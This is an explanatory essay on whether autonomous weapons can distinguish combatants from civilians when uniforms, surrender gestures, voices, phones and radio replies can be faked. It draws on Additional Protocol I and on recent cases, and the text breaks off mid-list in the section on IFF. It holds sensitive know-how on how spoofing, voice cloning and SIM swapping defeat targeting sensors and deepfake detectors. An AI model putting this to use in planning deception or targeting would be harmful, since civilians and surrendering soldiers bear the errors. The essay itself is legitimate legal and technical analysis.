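# Can autonomous weapons tell combatants from civilians when identity can be faked?

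## What distinction requires and how an autonomous weapon identifies a target

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, permits attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives such as tanks and radars. Lawyers call this the principle of distinction. To obey it, an attacker has to identify who or what it is attacking, usually from outward signs such as a uniform, a gesture, a voice, the shape of a vehicle, or a reply over the radio. These signs are identity cues, and an enemy can fake any of them. Spoofing means producing a false cue so that an observer or a machine misidentifies its source.

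Human soldiers fall for false cues too. But a rifleman judges the person in the sights at the moment of firing, while a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every person and object that might trigger it. The weapon's sensors and software then identify targets using only the cues they were designed to measure.

### Who and what an attacker may target

The main written source of the rule of distinction is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, publishes the treaty's text as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977). Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish "at all times" between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.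 Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so the same rule applies to a gun that automatically defends a ship and a drone that searches for targets.

Several major military powers are not parties to Protocol I. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025, but the United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey had done neither. The principle of distinction still applies to them under customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites a matching customary rule for nearly every relevant article, including those on distinction, direct participation in hostilities and verifying targets.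 The match is looser on the treatment of doubt.

Article 43 defines combatants as the members of a party's armed forces, except medical personnel and chaplains, whom the law protects separately. An attacker may target combatants whether they are fighting, retreating or asleep. People outside the armed forces are, with few exceptions, civilians, and Article 51(3) protects them "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". They therefore regain protection when they stop participating. Protection can also depend on motive. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them commits an ordinary crime and stays protected, but one who steals them to help the other side is taking a direct part in hostilities and may be attacked during the theft.

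Combatants can gain protection within seconds by becoming hors de combat, which means they are out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. Nobody may then attack them. Article 41 applies to a person who is in the enemy's power, who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or who is unconscious or too badly hurt to put up a defence. The protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The article covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or *should* recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat, so failing to notice is not automatically an excuse.

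Article 52(2) sets a separate test for objects. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank or a warship qualifies by nature. A hotel qualifies by use while troops are living in it, and a bridge may qualify by purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it. A civilian truck that carries soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way.

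### Doubt and the duty to verify

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects, but only for those with a normal civilian purpose, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, so an object shaped like a tank is not presumed to be civilian. Neither presumption covers doubt about whether an undisputed enemy soldier is trying to surrender, which falls under the "should be recognized" wording of Article 41.

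The rule is less strict for states outside the Protocol. According to the ICRC, the presumption of civilian status comes from the treaty, and an attacker not bound by it who is in doubt must assess whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack. The Protocol does not quantify "doubt", and how much certainty the law requires is disputed.

Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection. Feasible means practically possible given the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. Under Article 51(8), the attacker must still take every precaution to protect civilians when the enemy unlawfully hides behind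 them.

The duty to verify targets is hard to meet with a weapon that works alone, because a commander can study an area thoroughly before launch and still not know what will be there forty minutes later. Technical safeguards inside the weapon help, but in the ICRC's view they do not satisfy the duty by themselves, and the law may require the attacker to use another feasible weapon if it would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce the harm to civilians.

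### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition at the head of this section is the broad one that most governments and campaign groups use. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) take as the model case the US Defense Department's definition, which covers any weapon system that, after activation, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that a human supervisor can override, so long as they can engage targets without that person's input. In 2026, a group of government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on similar wording for "lethal" autonomous weapons, with an added condition about loss of life.

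This definition does not mention artificial intelligence. A landmine meets it, since the victim's weight triggers the explosion and no human chooses the victim. So do missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. A weapon that only navigates by itself or locks on to a target a person has already picked does not meet it. The ICRC also excludes software that recommends targets to a human who then decides, though such software must use many of the same cues.

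Armies today mostly use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under live human supervision. The ICRC sees that practice loosening, as the weapons are used against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place, and as targeting relies more on machine learning. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is close, so for now states have to rely on the general rules of distinction. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without opening treaty negotiations. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open.

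### From activation to attack

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. If a commander sends one to attack enemy tanks, the engagement has six steps.

1. Activation. A person sets the search area, the time limit and the target profile, then puts the munition into a mode in which it needs no more human input.
2. Search. The munition flies its pattern while its sensors sample the ground. Depending on the design they register light, heat, movement, sound or radio energy.
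3. Detection. The software picks out something that differs from the background, say a warm patch moving along a road. At this stage the patch could be a tank, a bus or a tractor.
4. Classification. The software measures the patch and compares the result with the target profile, which is a generalised description of a type of target: its shape, its infrared or radar signature, its speed and direction.
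5. Decision. If the match is close enough to pass a threshold that people set earlier, and nothing else blocks the strike, such as the edge of the permitted area or an operator's veto, the software selects the object.
6. Attack. The munition dives and detonates.

Identity enters this sequence twice. At classification, the software matches a sensor reading to a type of object, making a technical inference from a heat pattern and outline to "this is a tank." But an object's outline does not settle its legal status, so a second inference is needed, from "this is a tank" to "this is a lawful target." A human, not the software, makes that inference when activating the weapon, by assuming that whatever matches the profile in that area and during those hours will be a lawful target.

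An enemy can make either inference fail. With a heated decoy that has the outline of a tank, the technical inference fails because the software matches the profile correctly but the object is not a tank. If soldiers ride in an ordinary delivery van, the software correctly identifies the van, but the legal inference fails because it assumes that vans are civilian. The legal inference can also fail without any deception, and more dangerously, when civilians escape a battle in an abandoned army truck and are mistaken for soldiers.

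This division explains much of current practice. The legal inference is fairly safe for objects that are military by nature. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon triggered by the sonar signature, shape and course of a particular type of enemy submarine. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it, so the remaining risk lies mainly in the technical match. For people and borrowed civilian vehicles, both the technical match and the legal inference are weak.

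Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" by an autonomous weapon begins. Some say it begins when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can make the assessments that the law requires of people. It cites as a parallel the treaty rules on landmines, which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. If the ICRC is right, the commander has to satisfy the rules for every strike that could follow, across the whole area and period, whoever or whatever sets it off. The commander also has to understand how the sensors and the target profile would respond to spoofing. The ICRC calls launching without that understanding "tantamount to blind firing".

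That is a demanding standard for someone who does not know what the weapon will find. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, attributes this difficulty to how the strike is triggered. Because the weapon's surroundings trigger it, the people who configure and launch the weapon will not necessarily know the exact target, place or time. This also makes the weapons attractive, since they can react faster than a person and operate where the enemy has jammed communications.

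### Four kinds of identity cue

Whatever a sensor can learn about a target's identity comes as appearance, conduct, emissions or a cooperative reply.

| Kind of cue | What a sensor registers | Usual reading | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Shape, heat pattern, markings, clothing | A tank's outline means an enemy tank | The object is a decoy |
| Conduct | Speed, direction, posture, gestures | Raised hands mean surrender | The soldier is feigning surrender |
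| Emissions | Radar pulses, radio and phone signals, engine noise, voices | Radar pulses mean an air-defence battery | A cheap transmitter is copying the pulses |
| Cooperative reply | A coded answer to a radio challenge | The correct code means a friend | An enemy has the code or a recording of the reply |

A sensor can detect a target's appearance, conduct and emissions whether or not the target wants to be identified. A target can give a cooperative reply only if it has the right equipment and codes. For example, identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that sends a challenge and treats a correct coded reply as proof that the target is friendly. A family in a car has no such equipment, so its failure to reply is not evidence that it is hostile.

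These cues are different from legal status, which depends on membership of an armed force, intention, physical condition and what an object is being used for. No sensor measures those. For example, under the Protocol, an airman who has bailed out of an aircraft in distress is protected during the descent (Article 42), while a paratrooper on the way to a fight is a lawful target, yet the two can look the same on camera.

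An outsider would probably trust a visible weapon most as a sign that someone is a combatant, but the Protocol gives reasons for caution. Article 44(3) requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack or prepare to attack, but it accepts that in some conflicts a fighter cannot do so. Such a fighter keeps combatant status by carrying arms openly during the engagement and while visible to the enemy in the deployment before it. In that case, the rifle may be the only lawful marker. Yet under Article 65(3), civilian civil defence workers, who run shelters, put out fires and dig survivors from rubble, keep their protection even if they carry light personal weapons to maintain order or defend themselves. To reduce the risk of confusion, the article requires the parties to restrict these workers to handguns in areas of ground fighting. A human observer at close range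 can tell a pistol from a rifle, but an airborne sensor a few hundred metres away may not be able to.

Protective markings have the opposite weakness. A red cross on a roof is good evidence that a building is a hospital, but its absence doesn't show that the building isn't one. The Protocol provides a sign of three orange circles for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, but under Article 56(7) the duty to spare them applies even without the sign. Under Article 26, medical aircraft that fly over a contested front line without the enemy's prior agreement do so "at their own risk", but the enemy must respect them once it recognises what they are. They are legally protected throughout, but in practice that protection depends on recognition. An autonomous weapon cannot recognise a medical aircraft if its target profile has no entry for one.

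Gestures are harder still, because there is no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France, among others, regard a white flag as an offer to surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, thrash about or crawl towards the enemy for help, and a target profile would have to allow for all of these.

Every cue to a target's identity is indirect evidence. How strongly it suggests that the target is a combatant or a civilian depends on who else in the area could produce the same cue, by accident or on purpose. People interpret cues using context, such as what a road is used for or what happened there an hour ago. An autonomous weapon has only the context that someone supplied before launch or that its sensors can collect.

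### Two kinds of error

A weapon that sorts targets on indirect evidence will sometimes sort them wrongly, and the two possible mistakes kill different people.

A false hostile is an error in which a protected or friendly person or object is labeled a lawful target. Suppose an enemy moves its troops in ordinary utility trucks and an attacker builds a target profile around those trucks. The ICRC warns that civilians fleeing in similar trucks would be likely to trigger a weapon using that profile. The error would kill civilians in this case, but it can also kill soldiers who have surrendered or the attacker's own troops (fratricide).

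A false protected is an error in which the software labels a lawful target as protected or friendly. The ICRC describes two soldiers whose movements might look alike to a sensor, one laying down a weapon to surrender and the other about to shoulder a weapon and fire. If the software mistakes the second soldier for the first, the autonomous weapon holds its fire, and the soldier kills people on the side that deployed it or civilians that side was defending.

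Designers can trade one error against the other by changing how closely a sensor reading must match the target profile. A stricter match spares more civilians but lets more enemies through. In doubtful cases, the presumption in Article 50(1) favours wrongly sparing an enemy over wrongly attacking a civilian, which puts the risk on the attacking force. Armed forces accept that risk more readily in some settings than others. A ship's crew with a missile ten seconds away will want a loose match, and may have a good case for it over open sea with no airliner nearby.

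Deception can produce either error, and the law classifies deceptions by whether they exploit protected status. Ruses do not exploit it and are lawful. They include camouflage, decoys and false radio messages about where an army is going. Perfidy is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting trust in a legally protected status and betraying it, as when a soldier raises a white flag and then opens fire. A feigned surrender and a real one may produce the same sensor measurements. If an army responds to feigned surrenders by setting stricter criteria for what its weapons treat as surrender, it will lose fewer of its own soldiers to the trick but kill more enemy soldiers who are really surrendering.

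## Uniforms, surrender, voices and phones as evidence of who someone is

Besides raised hands, an attacker can judge who someone is by their clothing, a carried weapon, their voice or their mobile phone. Most of these cues can mislead even when nobody is trying to fake anything.

### Uniforms and carried weapons

A uniform is useful evidence because soldiers gain legal protection by wearing one. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (Corn, 2023) describes this as a trade in which fighters make themselves easier to identify and attack, and in exchange an enemy who captures them may not prosecute them for lawful acts of war. Under the Third Geneva Convention, militias and resistance groups that fight on a state's side must wear a fixed emblem recognisable at a distance, carry arms openly, answer to a responsible commander and obey the laws of war. States disagree about whether regular soldiers must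 meet the same conditions to keep their immunity.

In civil wars, members of non-state armed groups have no immunity to gain by wearing uniforms, as Corn points out, and they have a strong practical reason to dress like civilians. Ordinary clothes are therefore poor evidence that someone is a civilian, although a uniform is good evidence that the wearer belongs to an armed force. Even so, a uniform isn't enough to make an attack on the wearer lawful, since medics, chaplains and soldiers who have just surrendered wear one too.

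Sensors miss some of this evidence. A daylight camera can record the colour and cut of a jacket if it is close enough. A thermal camera, which many drones carry for use at night, detects heat instead of colour, so an army jacket and a farmer's coat can look much the same. A rifle is easier to make out than a badge, which makes it tempting to build a target profile around rifles.

A man walking along a country track at dawn with a rifle may be a fighter on his way to a position, a guard coming off a night shift at a warehouse, or a farmer who carries a gun because of thieves. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 men, 50 are fighters, 50 are guards for private businesses and 900 are farmers. One morning, 40 of the fighters, all 50 guards and 90 of the farmers are carrying rifles. A camera system that identified rifles perfectly would find 180 armed men, 140 of them civilians. A weapon that attacked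 every man with a rifle would therefore pick a civilian more than three times out of four.

The error is the legal inference that an armed person is a lawful target. Better rifle recognition would not prevent it, because the software had no technical fault.

More cues would help identify the man, but only partly. If he joins six others and they head for the front line, he looks more like a fighter, but a village night watch also moves in groups. If he stops outside a warehouse, he is probably a guard, and his status depends on his employer. An army sentry is a combatant, while a company's watchman is normally a civilian. If he fires, he may be shooting at a thief, which leaves him protected, or at soldiers to help their enemy, which allows them to attack him while he does it. A patrol that has spent two months in the district might know the watchman by sight. An autonomous weapon can use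 that knowledge only if someone has found a way to put it into the target profile.

All of this happens even without deception. A fighter can also avoid matching the profile by leaving his rifle at the position and walking there in a farmer's coat. The weapon then makes a false protected error, classifying him as a civilian. The remaining cues are where he goes and what he does when he arrives.

### Soldiers dressed as doctors

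Regular forces also use civilian disguise. On 30 January 2024, Israeli forces entered the Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank, and killed three men. *Israeli undercover forces disguised as women and medics kill three Palestinians* (Tufaha, Lidman and Shurafa, 2024) describes security camera footage of about a dozen people, most of them armed, wearing headscarves, scrubs and doctors' white coats. One carried a rifle and a folded wheelchair.

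The two sides agree on much of what happened. Israel's military said the men were using the hospital as a hideout and that one of them, Mohammed Jalamneh, had a pistol and was planning an imminent attack. Hamas said Jalamneh was one of its fighters. Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group, said the other two, brothers Basel and Mohammed Ghazawi, belonged to its armed wing. A hospital spokesperson said there was no exchange of fire, and the Israeli statement did not mention one.

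The disguise shows how one false cue can outweigh the others, whether or not it was legal under the law of perfidy. People at a hospital entrance would use clothing and a wheelchair to tell staff and patients from strangers. With those faked, the best remaining cue was the rifles, which were useful only once visible. Software that gave most weight to clothing would have labelled the raiders as protected. Giving most weight to rifles would have picked them out, but it would also pick out a hospital's own armed guard.

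Basel Ghazawi's case is even harder because the cues to his status conflicted and may all have been genuine. The hospital said he had been a patient since October with partial paralysis. Membership of an armed wing can make a man a lawful target, but a disabling wound makes him hors de combat. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights stresses in *Room 376, Ibn Sina Hospital, Jenin* (2024) that he was still undergoing treatment when the unit shot him at almost point-blank range. An attacker who had matched his face to a list of members would have identified him correctly but still not known whether the law allowed the attack.

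Disguises also do damage after the operation ends. The hospital's head of surgery told Medical Aid for Palestinians that staff had grown used to soldiers in civilian clothes coming to detain the injured, though not to killings (*Israeli forces raid hospital in Jenin disguised as civilians and medical personnel*). Each such raid makes a white coat weaker evidence that its wearer is a doctor. If an army responded by setting its weapons to ignore medical clothing, the resulting errors would be false hostiles, and some of the people killed would be real doctors.

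### Surrendering to a machine

Surrender protects a soldier in practice only if the other side notices the signal and understands it. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) reports that many military manuals accept laying down weapons and raising both hands as surrender. Other combatants have to improvise. A tank commander might turn the main gun away and order the crew to climb out. A pilot might announce the surrender by radio, jettison the aircraft's weapons and lower the landing gear, but there is no agreed standard for aircrew.

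A person who surrenders must make that intention clear. Jasutis and colleagues cite a case from the 1956 Hungarian uprising that later reached the European Court of Human Rights. An insurgent leader, Tamás Kaszás, had a pistol hidden in his coat. When this came out, a fellow insurgent asked him to give it up, a quarrel followed, and Kaszás drew the pistol. Government forces shot him. The court found that he had not clearly signalled surrender, and it described his intentions in drawing the gun as unknown. Drawing a pistol can be the first step in either handing it over or firing it.

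Ukraine has the richest public record of soldiers surrendering to drones, though in these cases human pilots interpreted the signals. A government programme called "I Want to Live" invites Russian soldiers to arrange a surrender in advance. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte (2023), in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones*, set out the procedure:

1. The soldier contacts a hotline and receives instructions and a meeting place.
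2. When a small drone arrives, the soldier keeps it in sight and raises both hands.
3. The pilot acknowledges by moving the drone up and down.
4. The drone flies off in an unmistakable direction, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops.

According to the instructional video quoted in *How to Surrender to a Drone* (Schneier, 2022), the drone leaves if its battery runs low, and the soldier waits for another and repeats the surrender gesture. By early 2023 Ukraine's defence ministry had counted 1.2 million inquiries to the surrender programme and posted a video of one soldier who used it, but it was unclear how many had surrendered this way.

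The raised hands are probably the weakest evidence in that sequence. Few people would turn up at an agreed place after a call to the hotline, put up their hands and follow a drone across a battlefield by accident. The pilot's reply also matters. If a weapon could not reply, the soldier would not know whether the signal had got through or what to do next.

Other surrenders had no such preparation. On 17 June 2025 a Ukrainian pilot was attacking a Russian infantryman with an FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft flown through its camera and usually armed with explosives. The man raised his hands as the drone approached, and the pilot broke off the attack and escorted him to Ukrainian positions, Ukrainska Pravda reported in *Ukrainian troops capture Russian soldier using FPV drone* (2025). This is an unusual way to surrender. In Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to Ukrainian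 FPV Drone*, a Ukrainian brigade notes that soldiers typically respond to camera drones such as the DJI Mavic instead.

Surrender gestures also vary. In early 2026, Ukrainian troops used a thermal imager to detect Maksat Meredov, a Turkmen national fighting for Russia. bne IntelliNews' *Turkmen soldier fighting for Russians surrenders to Ukrainian drone* (2026) reports that he waved a white flag at their drone and that the troops dropped him water, a note and a hot water bottle as they guided him in. A white flag is an ambiguous signal, but the pilot had time to watch what Meredov did next.

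*Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes a similar case in which a Russian drone guided a trapped Ukrainian soldier to Russian positions. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports Kyiv's account of a much larger surrender, in an operation that used robots behind enemy lines and armoured carriers packed with explosives.

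Nearly all of this evidence comes from the armies that took the prisoners, and an army has little reason to release a video in which its pilot missed or ignored a surrender gesture. So although the cases show that a person can surrender to a drone, we can't use them to estimate how often the attempt fails.

The June 2025 case is the hardest for an autonomous weapon. The man was a lawful target when the pilot began the attack and a protected person a few seconds later. A munition that stopped checking its target after selecting it would have killed him while his hands were up. To spare him, the weapon would have to keep classifying him during the approach, recognise the gesture from a moving camera, and still have room to turn away.

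### Wounds

Wounds raise the same timing problem, and the attacker's own weapon may have inflicted them. Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to FPV Drone Operated by Ukraine's 31st Brigade* describes a drone crew ordered to target two Russian soldiers in the village of Novosilka. A neighbouring unit's strike killed one. The other was injured, and the crew captured him with an FPV drone. If the crew had launched an autonomous munition with both men in its target profile, the profile would have been out of date after the first explosion.

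Software can register that a body is warm, lying down and still, but this also describes a sniper or a sleeping soldier, who are both lawful targets. Militarnyi reports that in the Kharkiv region in 2024, a Ukrainian unit found a wounded Russian soldier whose comrades had abandoned him. A drone dropped him water and a note with instructions, and the pilot then led him to safety. His response to the drop gave the pilot evidence of his condition and intentions that watching him could not have provided.

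### Whether a soldier can surrender to something that takes no prisoners

Lawyers have long argued about whether ground troops can surrender to aircraft. On the strict view they cannot, because an aircrew has no way to take them into custody. During the Iraq war, Apache helicopter pilots killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that no one could surrender to an aircraft. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte prefer the more common view that the answer depends on the circumstances. In their opinion, a drone pilot who can see a soldier, acknowledge the signal to surrender and lead the way has enough control to accept the surrender, even if the drone is unarmed.

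The US military's manual says an offer of surrender counts only if the other side can feasibly accept it. Jasutis and colleagues reject that condition, arguing that Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects soldiers from the moment they clearly express an intention to surrender, whether or not anyone can conveniently take them prisoner.

If soldiers who surrender are protected only when it is feasible to accept their surrender, an army could argue that nobody can surrender to an autonomous munition that has no means of accepting. The soldiers it targets would then lose a protection they would have had against infantry. If the protection applies regardless of feasibility, a weapon that cannot recognise surrender will eventually attack protected people. The second reading fits the wording of the treaty better, and it avoids rewarding an army for leaving the recognition of surrender out of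 its weapons.

### Feigned surrender

Fake surrenders have quickly made real ones more dangerous. Jasutis and colleagues collect several cases, including at least two ambushes in Iraq in 2003 that killed US Marines. Iraqis, some in civilian clothes, pretended to surrender and opened fire as the Marines approached. American soldiers then became far more likely to shoot Iraqi soldiers who did not behave correctly while surrendering.

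In Sri Lanka the response was more extreme. The head of the army said in 2001 that the Tamil Tigers, a separatist force, often hid suicide bombers among surrendering fighters, and that few of his soldiers would therefore risk taking prisoners and instead shot Tigers on sight. He was explaining why his army had reported many enemy dead and very few captives, and he had an obvious interest in blaming the other side. But it is believable that fear of fake surrenders made soldiers unwilling to take prisoners, and this matches what happened in Iraq.

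A surrender that looks fake may be genuine. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and Argentine fire killed a British lieutenant and two soldiers who went forward to accept the surrender. The incident is still disputed. One group of Argentines may have been surrendering while another, unaware of the flag, kept fighting. A sensor that treated everyone in the position as a single target could not distinguish the two groups.

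When armies can't trust a gesture of surrender, they tell people to put down their weapons, approach slowly in view and submit to a search. In Mosul in 2017, Islamic State fighters feigned surrender to carry out a mass suicide attack. When Iraqi forces demanded that they come forward in small groups, they refused, and that refusal was better evidence of their intent than their posture.

Surrender procedures can mislead too. In one training problem from Jasutis and colleagues, 40 soldiers lay down their weapons and walk towards the captors' trench, and at 50 metres half of them start to run. The runners may be attacking or fleeing their own side's fire. Jasutis and colleagues accept that the captors may attack them if the context suggests a trick, but the innocent explanation is a real possibility. Ukraine's military said that on 20 October 2025 a Russian drone killed a Russian soldier who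 was trying to surrender, as Euromaidan Press reported in *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* (2025).

A Marine who trusts a false surrender may die, but an army that sends a drone instead may lose only the drone. The army can therefore have its drones circle and give people time to prove their intentions, as long as the fuel lasts and its own troops are out of range of the people on the ground. This is a reason to require little evidence of surrender before an unmanned weapon holds its fire. The reason does not apply when the weapon is defending a ship or a trench, because a false surrender could then endanger the people there.

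### Voices

Armies listen to enemy radios and phones, and can identify a known person by voice when no camera can see them. Speaker recognition software turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then computes how similar the list is to one from a reference recording. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, distinguishes speaker identification, which attributes a recording to one of a set of known people or to none of them, from speaker verification, which tests whether a speaker is the person they claim to be. Both require a reference recording, so an attacker can use the software to pick out a commander whose speeches are on file but can learn almost nothing from it about an unknown civilian.

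Voice cloning produces artificial speech in a particular person's voice from a fairly small sample of it. The software can read out typed text or convert another person's speech into the target's voice. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available systems, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They tested the clones on a verification system set strictly enough that it should accept only one human impostor in 10,000. It accepted 43% of the clones from the weakest cloning system and 83% from the strongest.

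A fake voice could lead a weapon to target a civilian or spare a combatant. If someone transmitted the cloned voice of a wanted commander from a civilian's house, the weapon could classify the civilian as hostile. Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, discusses fakes that could persuade an enemy to hold its fire and lower its guard, such as a simulated surrender, a civilian distress call or a false medical evacuation.

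The usual defence is a second program that judges whether a recording is human speech at all. This detector gives each recording a score, and its user picks a threshold above which speech counts as genuine. Raising the threshold catches more fakes but rejects more genuine speech. Researchers rate detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine speech rejected. At an equal error rate of 1%, a test with 1,000 real and 1,000 fake recordings would produce about ten mistakes of each kind. A perfect detector would have a rate of 0%, and random guessing would give 50%. If wrongly dismissing a real plea to surrender is the worse mistake, an army can choose a lower threshold that lets more fakes through.

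Detectors of fake voices have become very good on some tests. The main public competition, ASVspoof, has had five editions. According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), the latest test set contains 16 kinds of attack, and the organisers compressed recordings in various ways to imitate real transmission. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) summarises the entries of 53 teams. Many did well, but performance fell when attackers had altered the fakes specifically to fool detectors, and when a neural network had compressed the audio.

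Later work has done much better than those entries. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), which describes a detector released in November, reports an equal error rate of 0.14% on the ASVspoof 5 test set of 680,774 recordings. The best competition entry's error rate was more than 18 times as high, though the contest restricted what training data its builders could use. The new detector also remained accurate on speech sent over WhatsApp, mobile calls and Bluetooth headsets. It was weaker on one type of synthetic voice and on audio that had been compressed twice.

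Detectors can work well, but a low error rate on one test set does not reliably carry over to another. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) compares many detectors on several datasets. One, MoLEx, had an equal error rate of 0.03% on a collection of English-language fakes and 31.94% on a set from a Mandarin competition. Hong and colleagues' detector scored 0.83% on fakes from the three cloning systems that had also supplied its training data, but 24.84% on speech from eight newer generators, which means it misjudged about a quarter of the real recordings and a quarter of the fakes. That test used only 326 recordings, so the exact figure is rough, but a thirtyfold increase is much too large to be due to chance.

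This matters more in war than in banking, because an enemy can choose a generator that the detector's builders have never encountered. King calls new generation methods a fundamental problem for detection, and adds that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. Competitions now try to reproduce the problem of unfamiliar generators. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the ImageCLEF 2026 contest, in which some teams had to detect fakes made by other teams, and nobody disclosed their generators in advance.

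Poor audio channels also make detectors less accurate. When Hong and colleagues added background noise at a tenth of the power of the speech, the equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training the detector on noisy recordings brought it back down to 2.55%. Noise is therefore easier to handle than unfamiliar fakes, as long as the builders know what kind of noise to expect. Conferencing software also distorts live calls by suppressing noise and compressing speech in ways that outsiders cannot inspect. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset by sending about 600 hours of speech through conferencing platforms. A training method designed around this dataset made detectors significantly more robust on unfamiliar platforms.

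These experiments used phones, apps and conferencing software, not military radio, where a few seconds of clipped speech may arrive through static and jamming. Most detection research uses calm people reading aloud, as *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes, and most detectors work on complete recordings rather than live streams. A frightened soldier shouting an offer of surrender into a failing radio would meet neither condition.

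Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech could establish only that a voice was human, and speaker recognition might establish whose it was. Neither would show whether an offer of surrender was sincere, or whether a commander was speaking live or someone was playing a recording from another building.

### Phones

A mobile phone is attractive to an attacker because it transmits identifying numbers as it keeps in contact with the network, which it must do to receive calls. One number identifies the handset and another identifies the SIM card, the removable chip linked to the subscriber's account. The network can estimate the phone's position from the masts that receive its signal, and a military aircraft with suitable equipment can often locate it more precisely.

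A phone signal gives the location of a particular SIM card. To conclude that the person carrying it is a lawful target, the attacker must also infer that the card is in the phone of the person who usually uses it, that this person is the one named in an intelligence file, and that the file is right about what the person does. Any of these inferences may be wrong even when the location is accurate to a few metres.

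*The Takhar Attack* (Clark, 2011), a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, investigates the US airstrike of 2 September 2010 on an election campaign convoy in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan, which killed ten people. The intended target was Muhammad Amin, a senior Taliban official in the province. US analysts had followed a network of calls to a SIM card and concluded that Amin was using it under the alias Zabet Amanullah. But Zabet Amanullah was a real person, a former Taliban commander who lived openly in Kabul, and the phone was his. The strike killed him. Amin was alive in Pakistan, where the researcher Michael Semple later interviewed him.

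The American officers who spoke to Clark maintained that they had killed the right man, and said they had been targeting the telephones, not the names. The tracking worked in that the aircraft found the intended phone, and nobody had spoofed anything. The analysts had heard the correct name but dismissed it as an alias.

Deliberate deception makes the evidence less reliable. In *The NSA's Secret Role in the U.S. Assassination Program* (2014), a former drone operator for the US Joint Special Operations Command told Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald that some Taliban fighters put their SIM cards in a bag at meetings, mixed them up and left with different ones. He said others, who did not know they were being tracked, lent their phones to friends, wives and children. An aircraft overhead would receive the same signal whether a fighter had swapped SIM cards or lent his phone to a child.

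An attacker can check a phone's location against a voice on the call or a camera image of the person holding it, so that the separate cues at least have to agree. Clark found that the analysts in the Takhar case had not run a background check on Amanullah, who was well known in Kabul. A few conversations there would have shown that he and Amin were two different men, which no sensor on the aircraft could have done.

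## Transponders and coded radio replies

A phone transmits the same identifying numbers no matter who carries it. Aircraft are too fast and too distant for anyone to check a face or a uniform. Air forces wanted a signal that an enemy could not borrow or copy, so they developed identification friend or foe (IFF).

### Challenge and reply

The trade magazine European Security & Defence (2022) traces IFF to a British problem on the eve of the Second World War. The Royal Air Force had built a chain of coastal radars that could detect aircraft about 160 kilometres away but could not tell British planes from German ones. The solution was a radio in each British aircraft that sent back a coded signal whenever a radar pulse reached it. Modern systems add a check on the code:

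1. Challenge. A ship, fighter or missile battery detects an aircraft and transmits a coded question towards it.
2. Reply. A radio on the aircraft, the transponder, receives the question and sends back a coded answer on a second frequency.
3. Check. A computer on the challenger's side compares the answer with the one a friend should give at that moment.
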